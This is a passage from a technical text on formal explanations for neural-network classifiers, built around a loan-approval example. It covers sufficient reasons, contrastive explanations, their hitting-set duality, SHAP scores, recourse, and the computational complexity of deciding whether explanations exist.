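| 0 or 1 | None | None |
| 2 | {1, 2}, {3, 4} | {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3}, {2, 4} |
| 3 | All four sets | All four sets |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1, 2, 3, 4} |

The check is easy here because raising a feature never lowers this network's output, so the worst case is always that every free feature is 0. A set is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when the bank approves the applicant with 1s on that set and 0s elsewhere. The seven sufficient reasons match one-to-one with the seven approved applicants whose features are all 0 or 1.

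A contrastive explanation guarantees much less than a sufficient reason does. Because {1, 3} is contrastive, some change to x₁ and x₃ reverses the decision, but other changes may not. With x₂ and x₄ at 1, the output is x₁ + x₃, and the bank refuses only if this sum is less than 1/2. If x₁ and x₃ both fall to 0.9, for example, the output is 1.8 and the bank still approves.

These sets have several other names. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) note in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* that some researchers call minimal sufficient reasons "prime implicant explanations" and minimal contrastive explanations "necessary reasons". Many papers also add "weak" to the name of an explanation that may not be minimal.

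### Adding and removing features

A set with either property keeps it when features are added. Adding a feature to a sufficient reason fixes more of the input, so the inputs that remain possible all still receive the same class. Adding a feature to a contrastive explanation lets more of the input vary, so the input that changed the class is still allowed.

The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, though an uninformative one. It is also a contrastive explanation, unless the network puts every input in the same class. Researchers therefore look for subset-minimal explanations, which have no proper subset that also qualifies. To test whether a sufficient reason S is subset-minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own. If any proper subset of S were sufficient, adding features back until only one was missing would keep it sufficient.

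A subset-minimal explanation need not be a smallest one. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) gives an example with three binary features. For the input (1, 1, 1), features 1 and 2 form a subset-minimal sufficient reason, although feature 3 is sufficient by itself. In the loan example, every subset-minimal explanation of either kind has two features, so each is also a smallest one. In the rest of this section, "minimal" means subset-minimal.

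### Each kind determines the other

The applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) has two minimal sufficient reasons, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The minimal contrastive explanations are the four sets made by taking one feature from each, because reversing the decision requires changing at least one feature in every set that guarantees it.

A hitting set for a collection of sets is a set that shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element stops it from being a hitting set. In general, the minimal contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

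A set S of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. To prove this, suppose some contrastive explanation C lies entirely outside S. Adding features to a contrastive explanation leaves it contrastive, so the set of all features outside S is also contrastive, which means that S is not a sufficient reason. Conversely, if S is not a sufficient reason, then the features outside S form a contrastive explanation that shares no features with S.

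Every contrastive explanation contains a minimal one, so S intersects every contrastive explanation if it intersects every minimal one. The sufficient reasons are therefore the hitting sets of the minimal contrastive explanations, and the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets. The other half of the theorem has the same proof with the two kinds of explanation swapped.

A feature that can reverse the decision on its own therefore belongs to every sufficient reason. For the refused applicant (1, 0, 1, 0), raising either x₂ or x₄ alone to 1 is enough to get the loan. The minimal contrastive explanations are {2} and {4}, so the only minimal sufficient reason for the refusal is {2, 4}. If both of those scores stay at 0, the bank refuses the loan whatever the other two are.

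A decision can have many more explanations of one kind than of the other. A bank with ten pairs of features instead of two would have ten minimal sufficient reasons for approving an applicant with perfect scores, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal contrastive explanations. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller difference in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, where they listed every minimal explanation for classifiers built from decision trees. Across six datasets, the average number per decision ranged from 1.8 to 59.2 for sufficient reasons and from 2.0 to 66.8 for contrastive explanations.

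### From faulty circuits to classifiers

The theorem comes from research on finding faults in machines. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, considered a device whose observed behaviour contradicts the description of how it should work. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that the contradiction disappears if we stop assuming they work. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets.

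Reiter's example is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output 10, which is 2 in binary, but the faulty circuit outputs 01. Gates X₁ and X₂ produce the last digit, so at least one of them is broken. If gates X₁, A₂ and O₁ all worked, the first digit would be 1, so at least one of those three is broken. The minimal hitting sets of {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, A₂, O₁} are {X₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}, and these are the possible diagnoses. (Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later found that Reiter's algorithm for listing diagnoses could miss some of them, and corrected it. The theorem was sound.)

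Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues applied the theorem to classifiers in 2020. The features replace the components, and a feature "works" if it keeps its value. The network replaces the description, and the contradictory observation is that the class is not c. A minimal contrastive explanation is then a diagnosis, and a sufficient reason is a conflict set, because its features cannot all keep their values if the class changes.

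A year earlier, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved a related result in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* about conditions that apply to all inputs. Any condition that forces a class must contradict every condition that forces a different one, because otherwise a single input could satisfy both and would have to receive two classes. In the loan example, "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1" forces approval for any applicant and "x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0" forces refusal, and these conditions contradict each other about x₁.

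The 2020 theorem covers the question "why not any other class?" but not "why not this particular class?". Suppose the bank offers a low interest rate when the output is at least 3/2, a standard rate when it is at least 1/2 but below 3/2, and no loan when it is below 1/2. The applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) gets the low rate but would lose it if any one feature were 0. So the only sufficient reason for the low rate is {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the minimal contrastive explanations are {1}, {2}, {3} and {4}, which is consistent with the theorem.

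Now suppose the applicant wants to know only what could have led to a refusal. The minimal answers are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, whose minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Neither hitting set is a sufficient reason for the low rate, because each guarantees only that the applicant gets some loan. Merging the two rates into a single class, "not refused", makes the theorem apply again.

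### Counterfactuals, adversarial examples and "even if"

A counterfactual is a particular input with a different class, such as the refused applicant (0.2, 1, 0.2, 1). The features it changes always form a contrastive explanation, here {1, 3}, but a counterfactual also specifies their new values. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, note that the two notions coincide for the nearest counterfactual when distance is the number of changed features. The features it changes are then a smallest contrastive explanation. This need not hold for other distances. If the distance is the largest change to any single feature, the refused applicants nearest to (1, 1, 1, 1) have all four scores just below 5/8, and the set of changed features, {1, 2, 3, 4}, is not a minimal contrastive explanation.

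Counterfactuals are usually short because, as *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) explains, some of their conditions can remain implicit. The bank might tell the applicant (1, 0, 1, 0), "You would have got the loan if x₂ had been 1." That is true only if everything else stays the same. If x₂ rose to 1 but x₁ fell to 0, the bank would refuse the loan again.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva make those conditions explicit. Their conjunctive counterfactual explanation lists the features to change, their new values and the features that must keep their old ones. For this applicant, one such explanation is that if x₂ rises to 1 and x₁ stays at 1, the bank will approve the application regardless of x₃ and x₄. Any minimal contrastive explanation can serve as the list of features to change, but the list of features to keep may be long. The researchers tested small ReLU networks on 21 datasets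 with 27 features on average. The average explanation changed 2.1 features and held another 20.6 fixed.

They also tried a stricter reading of counterfactuals, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On this reading, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds if B is true in all of the closest situations in which A is true. Such an explanation must cover every nearest input with a different class, whereas a contrastive explanation needs only one. For classifiers built from decision trees, a single decision could have as many as 17,697 such inputs, and the search did not finish within five minutes for 428 of 3,755 decisions.

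An adversarial example is a nearby counterfactual. As Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, the features it changes therefore form a contrastive explanation. A contrastive explanation does not always give an adversarial example, because changing the decision may require a large change to the features. For example, the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) has four minimal contrastive explanations but no adversarial example within ε = 0.3.

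A semifactual is an alternative input that keeps the same class, usually expressed with "even if". The bank could say, "Even if x₃ and x₄ had been 0, we would have approved you." Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, report that AI researchers have paid less attention to semifactuals than they have to counterfactuals. Semifactuals also have no agreed definition, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026). *Even-if Explanations* (2024) treats a semifactual as more convincing the more it differs from the original input, while Bassan, Huang and Katz describe a search for the closest one.

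Bassan, Huang and Katz also write that semifactuals coincide with sufficient reasons when distance is the number of changed features. This is correct only if the class must stay the same under every possible change to those features. A single semifactual guarantees only that one such change preserves it. For example, the bank approves (0.9, 1, 0.9, 1), which changes only features 1 and 3, but the remaining features, {2, 4}, are not a sufficient reason.

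### "Why this and not that?"

When people ask why one thing happened and not another, they may be comparing two actual cases. For example, a refused applicant might want to know why a friend with similar scores got the loan. A contrastive explanation does not answer this question, because it is defined in terms of only one actual applicant.

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines an answer in formal logic as having three parts: a statement about the first case, a statement about the second case, and a shared context that is true of both. Each case's statement, together with the context, must guarantee that case's outcome. The chosen answer is the one with the shortest total length, and ties go to the answer with the longest shared context.

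Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, and compare the approved applicant (1, 1, 0, 0) with the refused applicant (1, 0, 1, 0). The answer is as follows:

- In both cases, x₁ = 1 and x₄ = 0.
- The bank approved the first applicant because x₂ = 1.
- The bank refused the second applicant because x₂ = 0.

The two applicants also differ in x₃, but the answer omits it because x₃ makes no difference when x₄ is 0. The context is necessary because x₂ = 1 does not guarantee a loan unless x₁ is also 1. The refused applicant considered alone has two minimal contrastive explanations, {2} and {4}, and the definition does not favour the one that involves the friend's advantage.

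Geibinger and colleagues also define versions of the problem with only one actual case. In one, the task is to find the smallest difference between that case and a possible case with the other outcome. They prove that if there are only two outcomes and the description of the case is complete, the solution changes exactly the features in a smallest contrastive explanation.

### Importance scores

Many popular tools instead give each feature a number that is supposed to measure its importance. One of the best known is the SHAP score, which applies the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose all the features start out random and we set them to their actual values one at a time. Each step changes the network's expected output. A feature's SHAP score is the change when we set that feature, averaged over all possible orders.

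Suppose each of the bank's random features is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected output is then 1/3, and it rises to 2 once all four features equal 1. The four features play identical roles, so each gets a score of 5/12, a quarter of the difference. A second bank that paired x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄ would produce the same four scores, even though high values of x₁ and x₃ guarantee a loan there but not at the first bank.

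Scores can also point to the wrong feature. Suppose a model has two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 4 if x₂ = 0 and 0 if x₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), the only minimal sufficient reason is {1}, because x₁ = 1 fixes the output at 1 whatever the value of x₂. The expected output is 1.5 if both features are random, 1 if only x₁ is set to 1, and 0.5 if only x₂ is set to 1. Setting x₁ first lowers the expected output by 0.5, and setting it second raises the expected output by 0.5, so the SHAP score of x₁ is 0, while that of x₂ is −0.5.

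*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives other examples of this kind, including some with continuous features. It tests whether a feature is relevant, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) defines as belonging to at least one minimal sufficient reason. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) notes that using contrastive explanations in this definition gives the same features. This follows from the duality, since every feature in a minimal hitting set belongs to at least one of the sets it hits.

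These examples prove that SHAP scores can mislead, but not that they usually do. In their 2020 paper, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues trained a classifier built from decision trees to distinguish real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they compared the pixels with the highest SHAP scores to the pixels in the 100 smallest contrastive explanations they found. On average, 40% of the high-scoring pixels were also in the explanations, far more than expected by chance in images of 784 pixels.

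The explanations showed, as the scores did not, that some of the important pixels were at the edges of the image, where it was unclear why they should matter. Many of these pixels were contrastive explanations on their own, so changing just one of them could reverse the decision. The program that generated the fake digits tended to leave a few grey pixels near the edges, and the classifier had learned to rely on them.

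### Inputs that could never occur

The main objection to these definitions is that they treat every combination of feature values as possible. A sufficient reason must guarantee the class even for unrealistic inputs, which can make it too long to be useful. In the 2026 experiments by Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, minimal sufficient reasons for the ReLU networks had 19.7 features on average. The minimal contrastive explanations were much shorter, but a contrastive explanation can depend on a single unrealistic input that reverses the decision.

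Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are credit scores from two agencies, which never differ by more than 0.2 for the same person. Feature 2 is then unnecessary in the minimal sufficient reason {1, 2}, because whenever x₁ is 1, x₂ is at least 0.8, so h₁ is at least 0.8 and the bank approves. Over the full domain, {1} is insufficient only because that domain includes inputs such as (1, 0, 0, 0), which no real applicant has.

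The problem is worse for global sufficient reasons, which must determine the class of every input, not just one. Bassan, Huang and Katz observe that such a reason can omit a feature only if that feature never affects a decision, so it often includes nearly every feature. For the bank, the only global sufficient reason contains all four features.

The usual reply is to restrict the domain D to realistic inputs. If D contains only applicants whose two credit scores differ by at most 0.2, the minimal sufficient reasons for approving (1, 1, 1, 1) become {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. The minimal contrastive explanations become {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, since the two credit scores now have to fall together. The duality still holds because its proof works for any domain. With fewer inputs to consider, every set that was a sufficient reason remains one, and other sets may become sufficient reasons. Some sets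 may stop being contrastive explanations, but no new ones appear.

One can also restrict D to inputs near v, as Huang and Marques-Silva do, or require only that the class stay the same with high probability. Each of these changes weakens the original guarantee. For example, if the bank assumes that credit scores always agree but one agency makes a mistake, an applicant with x₁ = 1 can still be refused. The full domain is also safer when someone may try to deceive the network, because an attacker can choose inputs that would never occur naturally.

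## Deciding whether a contrastive explanation exists

An applicant who asks what would have reversed a decision assumes that some change would have. Whether that is true depends on which changes count. They might include any change, or only changes to particular features, small changes, changes the applicant could really make, or changes that result in a realistic applicant. For ReLU networks, most of these versions of the question are NP-complete, but some are much easier to answer in practice than others. A proof that no such change exists also means something different in each case.

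### Changes to a given set of features

Suppose a network assigns the input v to class c. Checking whether a set C of features is a contrastive explanation is a verification query. The input constraint P fixes every feature outside C at its value in v and lets the features in C take any value in their domains, while the output constraint Q requires a class other than c. With m classes, the check takes m − 1 queries, as checking robustness does.

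For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), the answer is "yes" for {1, 3} and "no" for {1, 2}. The "no" proves that the remaining features, {3, 4}, form a sufficient reason.

Any verification query can also be translated into a question about contrastive explanations. We choose an input that satisfies P and run the network on it. If the output satisfies Q, the answer to the query is "yes". Otherwise, we let P define the domain, treat outputs that satisfy Q as one class and all other outputs as a second class, and ask whether the set of all features is a contrastive explanation for the chosen input. It is one exactly when some input satisfies P and gives an output that satisfies Q. Deciding whether a contrastive explanation exists is therefore NP-complete, as *Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems* (Leofante and Lomuscio, 2023) also reports. Any complete verifier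 can decide it.

A small set C is often much easier to check because the features outside C are constants in the query. The network then in effect has only as many inputs as C has features, and networks with few inputs and few layers are quick to verify.

### Any change at all

The set of all features is a contrastive explanation unless the network puts every input in the same class. A contrastive explanation therefore exists if and only if the classifier is not constant.

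Researchers usually assume that the classifier is not constant. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, require a classifier to produce at least two classes, and Ignatiev and colleagues require every class to contain at least one input. Checking even the first, weaker assumption is as hard as verification. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved this by constructing a network that is constant exactly when a given 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable.

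The network has one input z for each variable a, and z can be any real number. Its first hidden layer computes a value for each literal:

α(a) = 2·ReLU(z − 1/2) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

α(not a) = 2·ReLU(1/2 − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

The value α(a) is 0 when z is at most 1/2, rises steadily to 1 at z = 1, and stays there. The value α(not a) is 1 when z is at most 0, falls to 0 at z = 1/2, and stays there. For each clause, the network adds up the values of the literals and caps the total at 1 by computing ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), where s is the total. It then adds the results for all m clauses to get a number M, and outputs

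g = ReLU(M − (m − 1))

On an input of zeros and ones, M is the number of clauses the assignment satisfies, so g is 1 if the assignment satisfies the whole formula and 0 otherwise.

Allowing other real inputs cannot raise the maximum of M. We can round each input value to 1 if it is above 1/2 and to 0 otherwise. If a clause is false under the rounded assignment, all its literals are false, and they all have the value 0 at the original input too. That clause therefore adds nothing to M, and every other clause adds at most 1, so M never exceeds the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies. If the formula is unsatisfiable, M is at most m − 1 and g is 0 at every input.

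If the formula is satisfiable, g equals 1 at some input. For the network not to be constant, g must also take another value, even if every assignment satisfies the formula. The input with every value equal to 1/2 ensures this. At 1/2, a variable and its negation both have the value 0, so every clause adds 0, which makes M = 0 and g = 0. (The same input had undermined the original proof that verification is NP-hard.)

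We assign an input to class 1 if g is at least 1/2 and to class 0 otherwise. The input whose coordinates are all 1/2 is in class 0, and it has a contrastive explanation exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

For example, the formula (a or b) and (not a or not b) is true when exactly one of the variables is true. Here m = 2, so g = ReLU(M − 1).

| Input (a, b) | Value of (a or b) | Value of (not a or not b) | M | g |
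|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The input (1, 0) is in class 1, so {a, b} is a contrastive explanation for the all-halves input. Changing only one of the features is not enough. If b stays at 1/2, both of its literals have the value 0, and a can make only one of the two clauses positive at a time.

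If we add the clauses (a or not b) and (not a or b), each of the four possible assignments violates exactly one of the four clauses, so M is at most 3 for all real values of a and b. Since m is now 4, g = ReLU(M − 3) = 0 everywhere. No change to a or b can move any input out of class 0, so the empty set is a sufficient reason for every decision.

In Sälzer and Lange's one-layer network, the query had to keep the inputs between 0 and 1. Wurm's network needs no limits on the inputs, so the hardness does not depend on restricting them.

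For a trained classifier, however, this version of the question is usually trivial, because one known input of another class settles it, and training data normally contain many. If the bank has ever refused an applicant with the scores (1, 0, 1, 0), then {2, 4}, the set of features in which that applicant differs from (1, 1, 1, 1), is a contrastive explanation. The question is hard only when nobody has seen the network produce a second class, as might happen with an alarm that has never gone off. A "no" would then mean that no sensor readings can set off the alarm.

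Regulators may ask whether there is any applicant for whom switching a protected feature, such as sex, would by itself reverse the decision. Known inputs help less with this question. Records of past decisions may contain such a case, but if they don't, there could still be one among other applicants. Wurm showed that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a network has no such cases, which is a form of counterfactual fairness.

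The proof adds an input t between 0 and 1 to the previous network and classifies by whether u = ReLU(g + t − 1) is at least 1/2. Switching the protected feature replaces t with 1 − t. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is always 0, so u is always 0 and the switch never changes the class. If it is satisfiable, some input gives g = 1. For that input, u equals t, and switching t from 1 to 0 changes the class.

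### Changes within a given distance

A network operator may care only about small changes to the input. A set of features C is a contrastive explanation within ε if some input within distance ε of v agrees with v outside C and receives a different class. Huang and Marques-Silva showed that such an explanation exists exactly when there is an adversarial example within distance ε of v.

- If C is a contrastive explanation within ε, the definition supplies an input within distance ε that has a different class. That input is an adversarial example.
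- If x is an adversarial example within ε, the features it changes form a contrastive explanation, as they do for any counterfactual. Since x itself lies within distance ε, they form one within ε.

"Robust within ε" therefore means that no contrastive explanation exists within ε, or equivalently that the empty set is a sufficient reason within ε. The argument works for any distance. When the distance is the largest change to any feature, local robustness queries are already hard, so deciding whether a contrastive explanation exists within ε is NP-complete.

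If the distance is the number of changed features, ε limits the size of the explanation. Izza and Marques-Silva state the equivalence for this case too loosely, saying that a particular set of k features is contrastive if and only if there is an adversarial example at distance k. Their proof establishes only that some set of k features is contrastive. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), the adversarial example (0, 1, 0, 1) is at distance 2 because it changes features 1 and 3, but the set {1, 2} is not contrastive.

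The explanations for the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1) change as ε grows, where distance is again the largest change to any feature. The worst case is always that every free feature falls by ε.

- If all four features can change, the bank refuses when ε exceeds 3/8, the robustness threshold found earlier.
- If three can change, one hidden unit falls to 1 − 2ε (or to 0 if that is negative) and the other to 1 − ε. The bank refuses when ε exceeds 1/2.
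- If one feature in each pair can change, both hidden units fall to 1 − ε, and the bank refuses when ε exceeds 3/4.
- If only one pair or only one feature can change, the other pair's hidden unit stays at 1 and the bank never refuses.

| Distance ε | Minimal contrastive explanations | Minimal sufficient reasons | All sufficient reasons, minimal or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.375 | None | 1: the empty set | 16 |
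| Above 0.375, up to 0.5 | 1: all four features | 4: each single feature | 15 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.75 | 4: any three features | 6: any two features | 11 |
| Above 0.75, up to 1 | 4: one feature from each pair | 2: {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 7 |

The duality holds at every distance, so the minimal sufficient reasons in each row are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations beside them. The rows have 1, 4, 6 and 2 minimal sufficient reasons. Huang and Marques-Silva write that this number never decreases as ε grows, but here it falls from 6 to 2 at the last step. If non-minimal sets are counted too, the number of sufficient reasons never increases, because a larger ε admits more inputs and every contrastive set stays contrastive.

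If the answer is "no" at a small ε, an approved applicant can be confident that small errors in the data could not have led to a refusal. For a refused applicant, the same answer means that no small improvement would have helped, though a larger one might have.

It also concerns only one input. Izza and Marques-Silva proved that if a classifier with real-valued features is not constant, then for every ε above 0, some input has an adversarial example within ε. If we move between two inputs of different classes in steps shorter than ε, the class must change during at least one step, and the input at the start of that step has an adversarial example at the end of it. (This requires that the domain contain the whole path, as the bank's does.) They conclude that nobody can certify such a classifier as robust, and they criticise verification competitions for testing robustness only at sampled inputs.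 Their conclusion is right for claims about every input, but the decision on a single input can still be robust. The decision on (1, 1, 1, 1) is robust within 0.3, even though an applicant at (1, 0.5, 0, 0) would lose the loan if either of the first two scores fell at all.

### Changes that a person can make

A refused applicant often cannot make the changes that a contrastive explanation lists. Suppose x₂ and x₄ are fixed by past events. The refused applicant (1, 0, 1, 0) then cannot act on either minimal contrastive explanation, {2} or {4}, and no change to the other two scores would help.

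Researchers call a change "recourse" if a person can make it and it would lead to the desired decision. In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) study how to prove whether recourse exists, a problem they call recourse verification. They use a list of constraints to define which changes a person can make. Some constraints concern one feature, such as "has applied before", which can go from no to yes but not back. Others connect several features, so that two more years of account history also add two years to the person's age. The inputs that satisfy all the constraints form the person's reachable set. The answer is "yes" if at least one reachable input gets the desired decision and "no" if none does. A method that has checked only part of the set and found no such input must abstain.

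The problem stays in NP under constraints like these, because a checker can test in polynomial time whether a proposed change satisfies them. If the constraints only hold some features fixed, the problem is to decide whether changing the other features can change the network's decision.

An accurate model can leave people without recourse even if nobody intended it to. Kothari and colleagues give an example with 150 borrowers and two yes-or-no features, whether the person has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Both features can change only from no to yes. The most accurate classifier approves everyone except people who answer yes to both, because 27 of the 42 people in that group did not repay. None of the 42 can leave the group, so none of them can gain approval, including the 15 who repaid.

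To verify recourse in real data, Kothari and colleagues list the reachable set by solving an integer program repeatedly, each time excluding the points already found. They then run the model on every point. This works with any type of model, and the same reachable sets can be used to audit many models. Because the sets can grow exponentially with the number of features, they split the features into groups with no constraints between them and list the possibilities for each group separately.

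They tested three types of model, none of them neural networks, on three consumer-finance datasets, using only constraints that apply to everybody. The table gives the share of refused applicants for whom they proved that no recourse existed.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity credit) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| German credit | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
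| Give Me Some Credit | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

On HELOC, the random forest and the boosted trees predicted repayment about equally well, so a lender could have chosen the boosted trees, losing little accuracy and leaving fewer people without recourse.

The results depended heavily on constraints that connect features. For logistic regression on HELOC, a method that accounted only for which features had to be whole numbers and which could move in only one direction seemed to find recourse for about 99% of applicants. Two popular tools for suggesting changes could not handle all the constraints, and they recommended impossible changes to between 2.2% and 57.7% of the refused applicants, depending on the tool, model and dataset.

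A search can also miss a contrastive explanation that exists. For the boosted trees on HELOC, one of the tools, DiCE, found no change for 42.7% of refused applicants, although about half of them had recourse.

A model's error rate is sometimes enough to prove that a contrastive explanation exists. Suppose that 10% of the good payers in a dataset have features that an applicant could reach. A model that refused every reachable input would wrongly refuse all of these people, so its error rate among good payers would be at least 10%. Any model with a lower error rate among good payers must therefore approve at least one reachable input. Kothari and colleagues prove this as a general theorem, but it helps only when the data are dense enough for reachable sets to contain other people.

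If an applicant provably has no recourse under constraints that apply to everybody, that "no" still holds when personal circumstances are taken into account, because they can only shrink the set of inputs the applicant can reach. A "yes" is weaker evidence because the approved input may be out of that person's reach. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such audits to flag harmful models but not to certify safe ones. In content moderation, by contrast, designers want a "no", because a "yes" can reveal that someone could evade the filter by changing superficial features.

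Their method cannot prove that no contrastive explanation exists when the features are continuous, because the reachable set is then infinite. For ReLU networks, a complete verifier can do so in principle, since linear constraints on continuous features can be included directly in a verification query. Leofante and Lomuscio used this approach with a network trained on HELOC, letting their verifier change only features that a person could alter.

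### Changes that lead to a realistic input

An explanation may also be useless because the only inputs that reverse the decision could never occur. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) pair the classifier with a detector, a second model that accepts only realistic inputs. A contrastive explanation then needs a witness (an input that reverses the decision) that the detector accepts.

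If the classifier is a neural network, adding a detector does not move the problem into a higher complexity class. When the detector is also a ReLU network, one can run the two side by side as a single network and still use just one verification query to check for an input that gets a different class and that the detector accepts.

Adding a detector has a much greater effect when the classifier is simple. Without a detector, even the smallest contrastive explanations for a decision tree are easy to compute. With a neural network as the detector, deciding whether any contrastive explanation exists becomes NP-complete, because just finding an input that the detector accepts as realistic may be hard.

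The problem is hard even when the classifier and the detector are both linear. Suppose an applicant has three yes-or-no features worth 3, 5 and 6 points. The classifier approves applicants with at least 10 points, and the detector accepts those with at most 10. An applicant with 0 points then has a realistic contrastive explanation only if some of the features add up to exactly 10. None do, so no such explanation exists. If both thresholds were 11, the second and third features would work. With many features this is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, although either model alone would be easy to handle. Amir and colleagues use a similar reduction for explanations with a limited number of features. The problem is hard because the features are yes-or-no. With continuous features, the two inequalities would form a linear program.

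A past applicant who received the other decision is still enough to show that some realistic change would reverse the decision, because that applicant is real. This does not work when the question is about a particular set of features. For the applicant (1, 1, 1, 1), a past refusal of (1, 0, 1, 0), which differs in features 2 and 4, does not settle whether realistic changes to features 1 and 3 would be enough.

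A "no" proves only that no input the detector accepts would reverse the decision, so a detector that wrongly rejects some real applicants can produce a false "no". Amir and colleagues acknowledge that detectors only approximate the set of realistic inputs. Another way to define a realistic change is to require that it respect cause and effect, but *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* reports that nobody has yet analysed the complexity of the problem under that definition.

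### Changes that survive noise or a new model

Good advice can fail if the applicant follows it imprecisely. To get a loan by changing only x₂, the applicant (1, 0, 1, 0) must raise it to at least 1/2, and at 1/2 the output is exactly 1/2. If x₂ reaches only 0.49, the bank refuses again. Raising x₂ to 1 is safer, since the bank would still approve if every feature were off by as much as 1/4. Raising x₄ to 1 as well increases this margin to 3/8.

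Leofante and Lomuscio proved that checking whether a given counterfactual remains valid under all errors up to a given size is coNP-complete. This is the ordinary local robustness problem, applied to the counterfactual instead of the original input. They tested counterfactuals that a popular heuristic had produced for their credit network. These remained valid under small errors, but most failed under larger ones.

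Deciding whether there is a counterfactual that remains valid under every possible error is in Σ₂ᵖ, because the problem has an existential quantifier followed by a universal one. Wurm leaves open whether a closely related problem, deciding whether a network is robust within ε for at least one input, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Advice can also fail when the bank replaces its model. Suppose the bank refuses the applicant (1, 0, 0, 0), who could get the loan by raising x₂ to 1. The bank then switches to a model that pairs x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. The new model refuses (1, 1, 0, 0), since neither of its pairs adds up to more than 1. To satisfy both models, the applicant would have to change two features, for example by raising x₂ and x₃ to 1.

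Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani, in *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity*, measured how often counterfactuals generated for one network also work on others. They trained up to five networks on the German credit data with the same design and about the same accuracy, varying only the random seed. They generated 50 counterfactuals for each network with two existing methods. With five networks, 79.2% of one method's counterfactuals worked on all of them, compared with 19.6% of the other's.

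They also proved that deciding whether a counterfactual exists that works on every model in a finite list is NP-complete, so it is no harder than for a single model. Their proof joins the models into one network that feeds the same input to all of them, because separate queries could return a different input for each model. Extra layers at the end check that every model has changed its decision and that none has a tie. The joint network is about as large as all the models together, and a single verification query on it determines whether such a counterfactual exists.

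In experiments on three datasets, this approach found a counterfactual that worked on all the models for every input tested. With 50 models it took about 12 seconds per counterfactual, though each network had only two hidden layers of ten units.

A bank usually has no list of its future models and may only be able to assume that each weight will stay within some interval, which allows infinitely many models. Verification then means deciding whether some choice of weights within the intervals leads to a forbidden output. Wurm showed that this problem is ∃ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Complexity theorists generally believe that such problems are harder than those in NP. The extra difficulty arises because the network multiplies unknown weights by unknown outputs of earlier units, so the constraints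 are no longer linear. It occurs even in networks without ReLU units, and narrowing the intervals does not remove it.

Wurm's proof uses networks whose connections can share a weight, as in convolutional networks, and leaves open the case in which every connection has its own weight. For a fixed counterfactual and a ReLU network, the problem remains in NP in that case. The outputs of hidden units are never negative, so a unit's z is lowest when all its incoming weights are at the bottom of their intervals and highest when all are at the top. Because the weights vary independently, z can take any value in between. Both limits are weighted sums with known coefficients, so guessing the active units again reduces the problem to a linear program.

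Marzari, Leofante and colleagues proved in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) that computing a counterfactual's robustness to plausible changes in a model's parameters is NP-complete. Because exact computation is unlikely to scale to large networks, they estimate the robustness and give a guarantee that holds with high probability.

A proven "no" from a search over several models means that no single set of new values would satisfy them all, although the applicant may still be able to satisfy each model separately. The bank therefore cannot give advice that is certain to remain valid whichever of those models it uses next.

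## Where explaining becomes harder than verifying

A complete verifier can decide whether a decision has any contrastive explanation, but people usually want a short one, because a list of hundreds of features is of little use. Finding a contrastive explanation within a length limit is still in NP, whereas finding a short sufficient reason is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This difference affects how many times a program has to call its verifier.

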